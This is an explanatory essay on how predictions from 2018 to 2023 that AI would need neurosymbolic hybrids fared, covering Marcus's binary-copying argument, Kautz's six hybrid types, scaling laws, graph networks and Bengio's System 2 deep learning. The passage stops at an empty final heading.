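# Predictions from 2018 to 2023 that AI progress would require neurosymbolic hybrids, and how they fared

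## What are neural networks, symbols and neurosymbolic hybrids?

Neurosymbolic AI combines two older approaches to building machines that can reason, neural networks and symbol manipulation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts. Symbol manipulation applies explicit rules to symbols and variables, as algebra, logic and ordinary computer code do. A system that uses both is a neurosymbolic hybrid. Researchers have built hybrids since at least the 1990s, but the subject became contentious between 2018 and 2023. Neural networks were improving quickly, and a number of researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, predicted that the networks would not improve much further without symbols. Others expected larger networks and more data to be enough. Much of the disagreement over who was right is about what counts as a symbol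 and what counts as a hybrid.

### Learned weights

A neural network consists of nodes, which hold numbers, and connections between them, which have weights. Input nodes take their values from the data, output nodes hold the answer, and hidden nodes are in between. To find the value of a hidden or output node, the program multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function.

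*Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus 2003, first published in 2001), describes a small network in which two input nodes feed one output node. Each input is set to 1 for true or 0 for false, and the output switches on when the weighted sum of the inputs reaches 1. With both weights at 1.0, the network computes OR, since either input is enough to switch the output on. Changing only the weights, to 0.5 each, makes it compute AND, since the sum then reaches 1 only when both inputs are true.

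In practice nobody sets the weights by hand. They usually start at random values, and a learning algorithm changes them slightly after each training example. The simplest such algorithm is the delta rule:

change in weight = η × (target − output) × a

Here *a* is the value of the node where the connection starts, and η is a small constant called the learning rate. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with hidden layers, adds a method for estimating how much each hidden node contributed to the error. It still multiplies each weight change by *a*, so if the node where a connection starts is at 0, the weight on that connection does not change, however wrong the output was.

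A language model is a neural network with billions of weights, trained to predict the next word of a text.

### Rules over variables

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something. In ASCII, a code computers use for text, the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in 2022, uses school algebra to explain symbol manipulation. In the rule x = y + 2, the letters are variables and addition is an operation. Setting y to 12 is a binding, which links a variable to a particular value. Adding 2 then gives x = 14. The rule works equally well for any other number, whether or not anyone has tried it before.

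The Nautilus essay distinguishes having symbols from processing them algebraically. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and Marcus thinks embeddings look remarkably like symbols. The two camps can therefore agree that neural networks contain codes for things, but they disagree about whether a network must also apply operations to variables, and whether it can learn to.

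### Copying a binary number

The best-known illustration of the difference comes from *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2003). The task is to copy a four-digit binary number. The training examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, which all end in 0, and each is paired with itself. When then given 1111, people answer 1111, but a network that Marcus trained only on inputs ending in 0 generally returned 1110.

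The rule f(x) = x works here. When x is bound to 1111, the output is 1111, and the rule also returns every other number unchanged, odd or even.

The network makes this mistake because of how training adjusts its weights. The rightmost input node is at 0 in every example, so the factor *a* is 0 for every connection that leaves it, and those weights keep their random starting values. The target for the rightmost output node is also always 0, so training only pushes the weights leading into it towards producing 0. Learning to copy the other three digits doesn't help the network copy the fourth, because the correction to the weights feeding an output node depends only on the error at that node. The output nodes share a hidden layer, but each has to learn its own connections from it.

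A second experiment by Marcus shows that the network did not fail simply because it had never been trained on a 1 in the last place. He added an input node as a switch. When the switch was on, the network should copy the number, and when it was off, it should invert it, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. Marcus trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, so the last input node often received both values, but to copy only the even ones, which end in 0. The network still could not copy 1111.

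The example's result depends on how the network is set up. The example assumes a multilayer perceptron, the plain layered network described above, trained with backpropagation. It also assumes that each number is spread over several nodes, one per digit. If a single input node holds the whole number and connects to a single output node, the network has only one weight to learn, and once that weight is 1.0 it copies any number. Even with one node per digit, the network can copy any number if its weights connect each input digit only to its own output digit. Marcus says that a network with those weights implements the rule, and he rejects the simple claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules. But training on even numbers does not lead to those weights.

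Later experiments support the basic result but suggest that it depends more on how the network is built and how the data are coded. Marcus reported in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that extra hidden layers made no difference. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) covers the related task of recognising identity, where a deeper network and a different coding of the data helped somewhat, but a larger hidden layer did not. Adding units designed to compare values helped much more. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) contains a mathematical proof about a similar puzzle. People who are told that the words AA, GG and LL are good and that AG and GL are bad can easily judge words made of Y and Z. The proof shows that a broad class of learning algorithms, including deep networks, cannot do this when each letter has its own node. The networks partly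 succeed when several nodes together code each letter.

The way digits are coded can greatly affect how well a network extrapolates. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) reran the copying task with five-digit numbers. A one-layer network trained on even numbers learned them almost perfectly but had a mean squared error of 0.99 on odd ones. When they swapped the code, so that the number 0 represented the digit 1 and the number 1 represented the digit 0, the error on odd numbers fell to about 0.00001. The swap works because the last input node is then always at 1 during training instead of always at 0, so its weights get trained. Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this a cheap hack, since it stops working as soon as more than one digit stays fixed.

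### Why a learning system needs a bias

Their more interesting solution was a convolutional network, which slides one small set of weights along the input and applies the same calculation at every position. What it learns about copying the first four digits therefore also applies to the fifth. Its error on odd numbers was about 0.00003.

Convolution is an inductive bias, or prior, meaning an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some solutions before it sees any data. The assumption is that what works at one position in the input works at every position.

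The copying task shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. There are 32 five-digit binary numbers. Training on the even ones fixes the correct output for those 16, but each of the 16 odd numbers could still go to any of 32 outputs. That leaves 32 to the power of 16 different functions, roughly a million billion billion, that fit the training data perfectly. One of them copies the number. Another rounds it down to the nearest even number, which is in effect what Marcus's network learned. More training on even numbers cannot rule out any of these functions, because all 16 even numbers are already in the training data. Any system that gives an answer for an odd number must therefore favor some of these functions over others on a basis that did not come from the examples.

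So the perceptron also has a bias, which is to treat each digit as a separate problem. Marcus concedes that its answer is mathematically sound, since the last digit was never a 1 in training. People make a different assumption. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that copying seems obvious to them because the positions in the input clearly match those in the output. Many tasks have no such match, such as sorting photographs of handwritten digits into ten categories.

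This makes it harder to say what the example proves about symbols. A convolutional network solves the task without anyone writing down a variable or a rule, which suggests that the right bias is enough. But convolution does the same thing at every position, which is also how a computer chip copies a number, as Marcus describes it. An advocate of symbols can fairly say that this builds part of the rule into the network's structure. Both sides can accept that a plain perceptron needs some help here, and still disagree about whether the help has to come from a designer or a network could learn it from broader training.

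### What a scaling law measures

The main alternative to designing a better bias was to use larger networks, more data and more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT series of language models, published curves they called scaling laws. The curves, drawn through measurements of many networks, relate a network's error in predicting text to its number of weights, the amount of its training text and the computing power used to train it. The error is low when the network gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. The curves are power laws, so each tenfold increase in network size cuts the error by about the same proportion, as long as data and computing power also increase enough.

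The Nautilus essay raises two objections. The first is that predicting words differs from understanding them, so a model's error can fall without its comprehension improving. The second is that the scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, like Moore's law, a long-running trend in chip production that arguably began to slow about a decade before the essay.

The copying task helps clarify the first objection. Researchers mostly measure prediction error on text that resembles the training text, which is closer to testing the network on more even numbers than on odd ones. Low error does not by itself show that the network has learned a rule that holds outside its training data. Anyone who expects scaling to produce reasoning must also assume that, at some point, a network can only predict text better by learning the rules behind it. This assumption is an empirical claim, and the curves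 do not show whether it is true.

### Kautz's six types of hybrid

Neural networks and symbols can be combined in many ways. The computer scientist Henry Kautz described six at a 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They run roughly from the loosest combination to the tightest. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists his classification among the most cited in the field.

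| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A neural network takes symbols in and puts symbols out | GPT-3, an ordinary language model, which works from words to words |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which a search through possible moves calls networks that judge positions |
| 3 | A neural network and a symbolic program work side by side | NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures: networks turn the picture and the question into symbols, and a program works out the answer |
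| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the training of a neural network | A network that learns from algebra problems solved by a symbolic mathematics program |
| 5 | Rules become part of the network's structure or of its training target | Logic Tensor Networks, which penalise a network during training when its outputs break a logical rule |
| 6 | A symbolic reasoning engine runs inside the neural network | None yet, according to Kautz |

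Kautz saw the most potential in type 6, but *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as a theoretical ideal. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), d'Avila Garcez and Lamb illustrate the difficulty with unification, which logic programs use to find the substitutions for variables that make two formulas match. Ordinary code does this efficiently, but it is notoriously hard to do inside a neural network. For practical work, they thought it best at the time to leave unification to a separate symbolic program.

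The looser types on the scale include many systems. Any language model belongs to type 1. A language model that writes a short program and runs it in a Python interpreter fits type 3 fairly well, and Kautz seems to accept that sort of reading. His University of Virginia research page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, is about giving language models formal reasoning tools, and it lists his 2025 paper "Tools Are All You Need".

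Not everyone in the field would go that far. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) denies that symbolic input and output make a language model neurosymbolic, which rules out type 1, but accepts a system that also runs the code the model writes. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) treat the field as a broad family of approaches. In a footnote, they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true.

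The choice of definition can determine whether a prediction counts as correct before any evidence comes in. Under type 1, the claim that progress would require neurosymbolic AI was safe from the start, because neural translation programs already took words in and put words out before 2018. The same claim was very risky under type 6, since a single major advance without a symbolic engine inside the network would count against it.

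## What did advocates of hybrids predict between 2018 and 2023?

Gary Marcus wrote or co-wrote at least seven texts between 2018 and 2023 arguing that AI would need symbols as well as neural networks. Other researchers argued along similar lines, usually more narrowly. It is easy to treat all of this as one prediction, but the texts mix four separate claims:

- The stall claim: neural networks without explicit symbols will soon stop improving at reasoning.
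- The built-in claim: designers must build symbols or structure in, because training will not produce them.
- The advantage claim: a hybrid will do better than a neural network alone.
- The trust claim: AI will not be reliable enough to trust without explicit symbols.

One of these predictions can be right while another is wrong. For example, networks might keep getting better at reasoning but still make too many mistakes for anyone to trust them, or a hybrid might beat a plain network that is still improving.

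### The stall claim

The claim that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, would stall came mainly from Marcus. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits and qualified nine of them with "thus far". The limits included the amount of data networks needed, their trouble with clauses nested inside other clauses, and their failure to tell causes from correlations. He traced many of the limits to the weakness that the copying task had exposed, poor performance far from the training examples. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but argued that in practice the data would always fall short of the variety of the world.

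By deep learning, Marcus mostly meant networks that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Language models instead learn from unlabelled text by predicting the next word, but it seems fair to apply his prediction to them too, because he also considered a closely related method. This was a proposal by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to train networks to predict the next frame of a video. Marcus thought it useful, but he saw no advance there towards open-ended inference, which means drawing conclusions that a text does not spell out.

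Parts of the paper are concrete enough to test. Marcus wrote that commonsense reasoning was essentially outside what deep learning was suited to. His examples, from earlier work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He also proposed four harder challenges for AI systems: answering open questions about any video or text, passing school science tests that require inference, getting better at one game by learning another, and assembling things such as shelves from the instructions. He meant the challenges as goals for research and did not predict that networks would fail them by any particular year.

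Marcus was blunter in *The Next Decade in AI*. By 2020 he could test GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. When told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. He wrote that more data alone would probably not fix such errors, and he compared waiting for reasoning to emerge from larger training sets to waiting for a miracle. As evidence, he cited Meena, a Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2. Meena's replies were fluent, but in one conversation it named the same band as its favourite and its least favourite. The problem had therefore persisted after one nearly tenfold increase in data, which is weak evidence about what the next few increases would do.

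In his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus wrote that scaling deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", a more cautious claim than the title. He relied on research from DeepMind and elsewhere, which had found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense in models larger than GPT-3, and on a Google paper, which had concluded that larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

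Later that year LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning described Marcus as believing that deep learning could make no further progress. Marcus denied this in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, an essay in the magazine Noema. He thought that deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning and handling new combinations of familiar parts. Better reasoning by networks alone therefore counts against his claim that deep learning would stall, in a way that better image generators and more fluent chatbots do not.

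### The built-in claim

Several researchers held some form of the built-in claim, but they disagreed widely about how much to build in. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, wanted structure inside the neural network, which is a weaker demand than adding a symbolic engine. Most of them worked at DeepMind. Their proposal was the graph network, which represents a situation as a set of things and the relations between pairs of them. For balls joined by springs, one step of the calculation looks roughly like this:

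effect of a spring on a ball = f(spring, ball at one end, ball at the other end)

new state of a ball = g(old state, sum of the effects reaching it)

Here f and g are small neural networks, and training sets their weights. The same f applies to every spring and the same g to every ball, so adding balls requires no new weights. In earlier experiments by Battaglia and others, networks of this kind learned to predict a single step and could then simulate thousands of steps. They also worked with half or twice as many objects as in training.

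The designers of a graph network supply only the assumption that the world consists of things and relations, and the network learns what the relations do. Battaglia and colleagues suggested that assumptions of this kind are "an essential ingredient for human-like intelligence", but they called graph networks only a stepping stone. They admitted that graphs were an awkward way to express recursion or conditional steps, which ordinary programs handle easily.

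It is hard to say what would refute "Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks" (2018). The paper treats self-attention, the core of the transformer design behind the GPT models, as a form of graph network in which every word in a text connects to every other. Ashish Vaswani, lead author of the paper that introduced the transformer, also co-wrote this one. The later success of language models therefore doesn't count against the paper. It does suggest that a very loose structure can achieve a lot, since a graph that connects everything to everything assumes little about which relations matter.

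Marcus wanted much more knowledge built into AI systems. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Davis gave a recipe for common sense that starts with frameworks for time, space, causality, physical objects and people, and adds a human-like learning system last. They said this had to be done but set no date. Marcus reprinted the recipe in 2020 and saw nothing in GPT-2 that called for changing it. He strongly suspected that such frameworks had to come before any serious progress towards robust AI.

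Marcus, Davis and a colleague had written out general axioms about containers, for instance that two objects cannot overlap in space and that a closed container surrounds a cavity. In one of Marcus's examples, a robot that started with some of these axioms might work out where the water leaves a kettle of an unfamiliar shape. He argued that built-in knowledge narrows the possibilities a learner has to search, which is also why convolution helps. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had told him in a 2019 debate that convolution was acceptable because it took only three lines of code, but Marcus saw no reason to limit built-in knowledge to so little.

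Marcus put the claim more weakly in the Noema essay. He wrote that a system could learn symbol manipulation, and that to his knowledge nobody had ever denied it. He argued that either symbol manipulation was innate or something else innate made it possible to learn. As the copying task shows, this weaker claim can hardly be false. Marcus added that any new idea that let networks learn symbols would count, by definition, as part of the innate foundation.

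In the same essay, Marcus sorted systems into those that have symbol manipulation from the start, those that can learn it with the right training, and those that cannot fully learn it even with that training. He thought current deep learning appeared to belong to the third group. One of his examples was Minerva, a Google model that scored 50% on a hard high-school mathematics exam but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. If a network of the same general kind learned to multiply reliably without outside help, that would be evidence against his view.

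d'Avila Garcez and Lamb expected symbols to come out of training. In the cycle they proposed in 2020, a neural network learns from data, a program extracts rules from the network, a symbolic system reasons with the rules, and the results constrain further training. What they thought networks lacked was full first-order logic, which has variables and terms such as "every" and "some". Networks could represent propositional logic, which deals only in whole statements such as "Ann is Bob's mother". They could also represent parts of first-order logic, but nobody had yet managed all of it.

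For example, a network can learn to recognise ancestors in families like those in its training data, but the rule that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor works for a family line of any length. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb thought this sort of reasoning needed symbols, although they left open whether it should happen inside or outside the network.

### The advantage claim

Nearly all of these advocates made the advantage claim, which was the safest of the four claims. In January 2018 Marcus wrote only that integrating deep learning with symbolic systems "may be" the right move, and listed it as one of four things to try, along with learning from unlabelled data, borrowing from psychology and setting harder tests. By December, in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he was more confident that neither deep learning nor symbols would be enough alone. He thought it "far more likely"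 that the two would coexist, with networks doing much of the perception and symbols playing a vital role in abstract reasoning. His best guess was that some but not all parts of a generally intelligent system would work by symbol manipulation. He conceded that nobody had formally proved any limits on deep learning, so his case rested on deep learning's poor results up to then.

The 2022 Nautilus essay gives four reasons for preferring hybrids:

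1. Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and learning it all again from scratch would be foolhardy.
2. Deep learning still struggled with arithmetic, so a hybrid might be more powerful than either part.
3. Symbols were better at many basic operations, such as exact calculation, relating parts to wholes and querying large databases. They also suited formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification.
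4. Neural networks are black boxes, and connecting them to explicit symbols could make them easier to understand.

Marcus's point about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because in 2020 he had counted Wikipedia as symbolic knowledge, and language models were already learning from text of that kind. His points about arithmetic and databases are stronger, but a very modest hybrid, a neural network with access to a calculator and a database, would satisfy them.

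The broad definition of a hybrid made it even harder to disprove the claim that hybrids have an advantage. The successful hybrids that Marcus listed in 2020 included Google Search, AlphaGo and an OpenAI robot that turned a Rubik's cube with a neural network while a conventional algorithm worked out the moves. The claim is testable only if someone specifies which hybrid will beat which network, and at what task.

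Henry Kautz came a little closer to that in his 2020 lecture "The Third AI Summer", where he favoured type 6, the symbolic engine inside a neural network. According to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, Kautz thought such a system should be capable of combinatorial reasoning, in which the number of possibilities grows very quickly. No complete example existed yet, so nobody could compare one with a plain network.

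### The trust claim

Marcus's most ambitious argument was about reliability. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus defined robust AI as AI that people can count on to apply what it knows to a wide range of problems, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. If we cannot count on an AI in this way, he wrote, we should not trust it. He proposed four steps towards it:

1. Build hybrid architectures that combine learning with operations over variables.
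2. Give them large stores of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, resting on partly innate frameworks.
3. Develop tools for reasoning with that knowledge, even when it is incomplete.
4. Develop ways for the system to form cognitive models, which keep track of the people and things in a situation as it changes. A reader of *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, keeps track of who believes that Juliet is dead.

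Marcus made a "strong prediction" that robust AI would have to combine learning with symbol manipulation. He expected the work to take up much of the next decade and did not promise that the four steps would be sufficient. He also hedged, writing that AI needed to combine deep learning and symbol manipulation "or something like them".

Unusually, Marcus said what would count as winning and losing. If a neural network succeeded and its parts turned out to map perfectly onto symbol manipulation, both neural networks and symbols would have won. If none of its parts did, symbols would have lost. The test is fair but hard to apply, because it requires understanding how the network works internally. It also doesn't cover a network in which only some parts map onto symbol manipulation, which is the outcome Marcus had guessed in 2018.

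d'Avila Garcez and Lamb took a similar line. They endorsed the argument that trustworthy AI needs a sound reasoning layer combined with deep learning, where "sound" means that the system draws only conclusions that follow from its premises. Part of their concern was explanation. A symbolic system can show the steps that led to an answer, whereas a network can show only how activity spread through its nodes.

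Lenat and Marcus made the trust claim most plainly in August 2023, when chatbots were already in wide use. Their paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, suggested that "any trustworthy general AI will need to hybridize" language models with a more formal approach. Their model for the formal part was Cyc, which Lenat had launched in 1984 to write down common sense by hand in logical form. An inference engine draws conclusions from these statements, and people can check every step and the origin of every piece of knowledge. Language models, in contrast, produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct.

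Cyc was an awkward example to choose, because Marcus had written in 2020 that it had taken thousands of person-years and that the payoff so far was not compelling. Cyc could draw subtle inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into logic by hand. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company that built it, possibly because it was a closed system.

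The argument also has a gap, because valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and a person or a neural network still has to supply them. Logic is easier to audit, but that does not mean AI without it can never be reliable enough.

### Time limits and tests

Only the test for *The Next Decade in AI* below comes from its author. For each of the other texts, the test is the result that would count most clearly against the text as worded.

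| Text | Claims | Hedges | Time limit | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, *A Critical Appraisal*, January 2018 | Stall, advantage | "may well", "thus far" | None | Networks alone handle commonsense reasoning |
| Battaglia and colleagues, June 2018 | Built-in (structure only), advantage | "suggest", "stepping stone" | None | Networks with no bias towards relations generalise just as well |
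| Marcus in Nautilus, December 2018 | Advantage | "far more likely", "best guess" | None | A generally intelligent system has no symbolic parts |
| Marcus and Davis, *Rebooting AI*, 2019 | Built-in | None in the recipe | None | A system gains common sense without built-in frameworks |
| Marcus, *The Next Decade in AI*, February 2020 | All four | "or something like them", "probably" | "Within a few years" for a change of opinion | No part of a successful network maps onto symbol manipulation |
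| Kautz, "The Third AI Summer", 2020 | Advantage | "should" | None in d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's account | Too general to test |
| d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, December 2020 | Built-in (exact reasoning only), advantage, trust | "thus far", "at present" | None | A network masters full first-order logic without a symbolic system |
| Marcus in Nautilus, March 2022 | Stall, advantage, trust | "may already", "very likely" | None | Scaling alone keeps improving reasoning |
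| Marcus in Noema, 2022 | Stall (reasoning only), built-in | "appear", "some caveats" | None | A network of the current kind learns reliable multiplication |
| Lenat and Marcus, August 2023 | Trust | "suggest" | None | A general AI earns trust without a formal reasoning component |

Only one prediction had an explicit deadline, and it was about people's opinions rather than the technology. Marcus predicted in 2020 that within a few years many people would wonder why deep learning researchers had tried for so long to do largely without symbols. The prediction is nearly impossible to prove wrong because "many people" could mean almost any number.

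Other claims are also too vague to score, including the one in Noema that something must be innate. The claim that trustworthy AI needs a hybrid cannot be proved wrong until someone specifies how reliable a trustworthy system must be and how small the symbolic part of a hybrid can be. The claim that deep learning "may well" be approaching a wall gives no date and, taken literally, is compatible with almost any result.

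That last reading is too generous, though. In 2018 Marcus put commonsense reasoning outside the scope of deep learning, and in 2020 he said that waiting for larger training sets to produce reasoning was like waiting for a miracle. Readers could reasonably take him to mean that neither would happen soon, and we can check whether either did. The same goes for his doubts about multiplication.

The accuracy of his 2022 Nautilus essay depends heavily on which sentence one scores. He wrote that we are "very likely going to need to revisit" symbol manipulation, but only that scaling "may" already be near its limits. The more confident claim is much easier to satisfy, since researchers could revisit symbols and adopt nothing more than a calculator.

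## What did "System 2" deep learning call for, and did it require explicit symbols?

Yoshua Bengio shared many of Marcus's worries about neural networks, but he wanted to solve the problems within the networks themselves. He set out his plan in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), a lecture he gave in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He asked whether larger datasets, larger models and faster computers would be enough. He thought AI was still far from human level. It needed too many examples, relied on people to label them and made stupid errors.

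Bengio borrowed two labels from psychology to describe what deep learning lacked. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious, and he thought existing deep learning already did this sort of work. System 2 is slow, deliberate and sequential, and covers planning and reasoning. He assigned it to future deep learning. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) illustrates the difference with a driver who chats to a passenger on the way home, then meets a roadblock and has to ask for quiet to think.

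Bengio's slides put language under System 2. But Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularized the two labels, said at a conference in February 2020 that System 1 certainly knows language, and that System 2 involves a certain manipulation of symbols. Kahneman's version fits the language models of the time better, since they were fluent but poor at reasoning.

### Learning when the world changes

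Above all, Bengio wanted System 2 deep learning to generalize beyond the training data. Learning theory usually assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so each kind of example is about as common in both. The copying task breaks this assumption, so a learner needs another to replace it.

Bengio instead assumed that most changes come from an intervention on one or a few causes, while everything else works as before. Locking some doors in a maze can completely change the best route, but it does not change how doors or walls work. A learner that divides its knowledge into the right pieces would need to update only one or two of them.

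Goyal and Bengio use altitude and temperature to show why knowledge should be divided into causal pieces. Suppose each has ten possible levels. A model that works from cause (altitude) to effect (temperature) needs 9 numbers for how common each altitude is and 90 for how likely each temperature is at each altitude. If the next batch of data comes from a more mountainous region, only the 9 numbers change. A model that works from temperature to altitude also has 99 numbers, but it may have to relearn all of them. In simulations of this kind by Bengio and others, the cause-to-effect model adapted faster. The gap was clearest after about 10 to 30 new examples, and with enough data both models recovered completely.

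That last result counts against the view that structure is indispensable. Goyal and Bengio accept that built-in assumptions act like "training data in disguise", and that the advantage of these assumptions may shrink when the dataset is very large. Their case for them rests on new situations with only a few examples to learn from.

### Attention and the consciousness prior

The main tool in Bengio's plan was attention, which language models already used. Each item in a collection gets a key, which works roughly like a name or type, and a value, which holds its content. The part of the network that needs information produces a query. The program compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

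result = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the queries, K the keys and V the values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns scores into weights. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the result is almost exactly the first item's value.

Goyal and Bengio argue that attention implements variable binding. In a plain network, a node always takes input from the same nodes. Attention selects the inputs each time, so one calculation can work on any object whose key matches the query. But the binding is approximate, because the result usually mixes in a little of every other item. They acknowledge that existing networks lacked discrete types, all-or-nothing choices and a way to reason about which pieces of knowledge to combine.

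The "consciousness prior" adds a tight limit on how much the network attends to at once. Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, divided an AI system's internal state into a very large unconscious part and a tiny conscious part, which holds the current thought. By consciousness he meant only what someone is aware of at a given moment and can report. Each thought comes from a step like this:

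new thought = C(whole state, previous thought, random noise)

C is a neural network that uses attention to pick out a few elements of the whole state. These elements form a thought, which should support a useful prediction. When a pile of blocks topples, for example, it is very hard to predict where each block will land, but it may be easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table.

Bengio did not know how to train the network to pick the right elements. If training rewards only accurate predictions, the network can pick elements that are trivial to predict and leave out everything important. He suspected that the answer would eventually involve the rewards of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

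### A worked example of a sparse factor graph

By 2019 Bengio was describing the consciousness prior as a sparse factor graph. A factor graph breaks the probability of a whole situation into factors that each cover some of the variables, and it is sparse if each factor covers only a few. Bengio's example was the sentence "if I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which makes a strong prediction from very little information.

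Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Three yes-or-no variables describe the ball: whether it starts in a hand, whether the hand opens, and whether the ball is on the floor a second later. One factor, f, connects them:

| In the hand? | Hand opens? | f if on the floor | f if not on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
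| No | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equal values in the last two rows mean that f has nothing to say about a ball that nobody is holding. Now add a phone, with three variables of its own and the same factor:

probability of the whole situation ∝ f(ball variables) × f(phone variables)

Suppose the ball is in the hand and the hand opens. The phone's factor multiplies both possible outcomes for the ball by the same amount, so it cancels out. The chance that the ball ends up on the floor is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01), or 99%. We can therefore reason about the ball without considering the phone.

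The six variables have 64 possible combinations, but f has only 8 entries. Ten objects would have 30 variables and more than a billion combinations, and the same 8 entries would still be enough if the objects didn't affect each other. If the phone could knock the ball off a shelf, the graph would need another factor connecting the two.

Bengio (2021), in *From Conscious Processing to System 2 Deep Learning*, replaced the ball with a phone and then with a "ZOG", a made-up object. People assume that a ZOG will fall too, if it is something a hand can hold. Marcus's copying network could not generalize in this way.

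The example is easy because a person has already chosen the variables and filled in the table. In Bengio's plan, the network had to learn both from raw data, which lack this structure. For example, nobody can reliably predict one pixel of a photograph from three others. In 2021, learning the variables and mechanisms together was still at the top of his list of open problems.

### Modules that rarely interact

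In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Goyal, Lamb and colleagues built and tested one part of the plan. They divided a network into several small modules, each with its own memory and weights. At every step the modules compete to read the input. Only the winners update their memories, and they can also use attention to read from the other modules. The design is based on the assumption that most things in the world behave independently most of the time, like balls that affect each other only when they collide.

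Goyal and colleagues trained networks to read a short sequence, wait through 50 blank steps and then reproduce the sequence. They tested the networks with 200 blank steps. They also trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in images 14 pixels wide, and tested them on larger images.

| Network | Copying error, 200 blanks | Accuracy, 19 pixels wide | Accuracy, 24 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
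| Six modules, four active | 0.00 | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | Not given | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Relational memory core, which shares information freely between memory slots | 0.13 | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 51.6% | 22.9% |
| LSTM, an older design with a single memory | 3.56 | 52.2% | 21.9% |

The copying result is clear, although the relational memory core came close without independent modules. The digit results are less robust, since letting five modules update instead of four eliminated the advantage, and even the best network got most of the largest images wrong. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, and Goyal and colleagues were not trying to beat highly tuned competitors. The experiments show that structure can help when data are limited, but not that a much larger transformer would need it.

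By 2021 Bengio's group had moved closer to symbols. One of its designs, the neural production system, has built-in slots for rules and variables, but their content is learned in training. Each rule is a small neural network, and the system selects which rules to apply to a few variables at a time. When the group trained it on arithmetic, it learned separate rules for addition, subtraction and multiplication. When they trained it on images of digits that moved or turned, each rule came to perform one of the movements.

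### The list of inductive biases

Goyal and Bengio collected these ideas into a longer list of assumptions they thought future networks should have. The main ones are below, and some of the examples are new.

| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The variables used in deliberate thought can mostly be put into words | "Ball", "hand" and "drop", but not the muscle movements of cycling |
| These variables are often causes and effects | Altitude affects temperature, but not the reverse |
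| Changes usually start with one or a few variables | Someone locks a door |
| Stable knowledge should change slowly and other knowledge quickly | How objects fall, compared with where the ball is now |
| Each piece of knowledge involves only a few variables | The dropping factor |
| The same knowledge applies to many things | Any hungry person looks for food |
| Chains of cause and effect are short, even across long gaps in time | Leaving the keys at work in the morning and being unable to get in at night |
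| Expectations and the senses work together at every level | Finding the way through a dark but familiar room |

None of this requires anyone to write down facts about balls or food, so it needs far less built-in knowledge than Marcus's frameworks for space, time and causality, though more than the transformer provides. In a version of the paper revised in 2022 or later, Goyal and Bengio call larger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient" without further biases. Their position is flexible, though, because they count how a network is trained as a possible bias and list scaling among the other ways to narrow the gap with humans.

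### Did the plan need explicit symbols?

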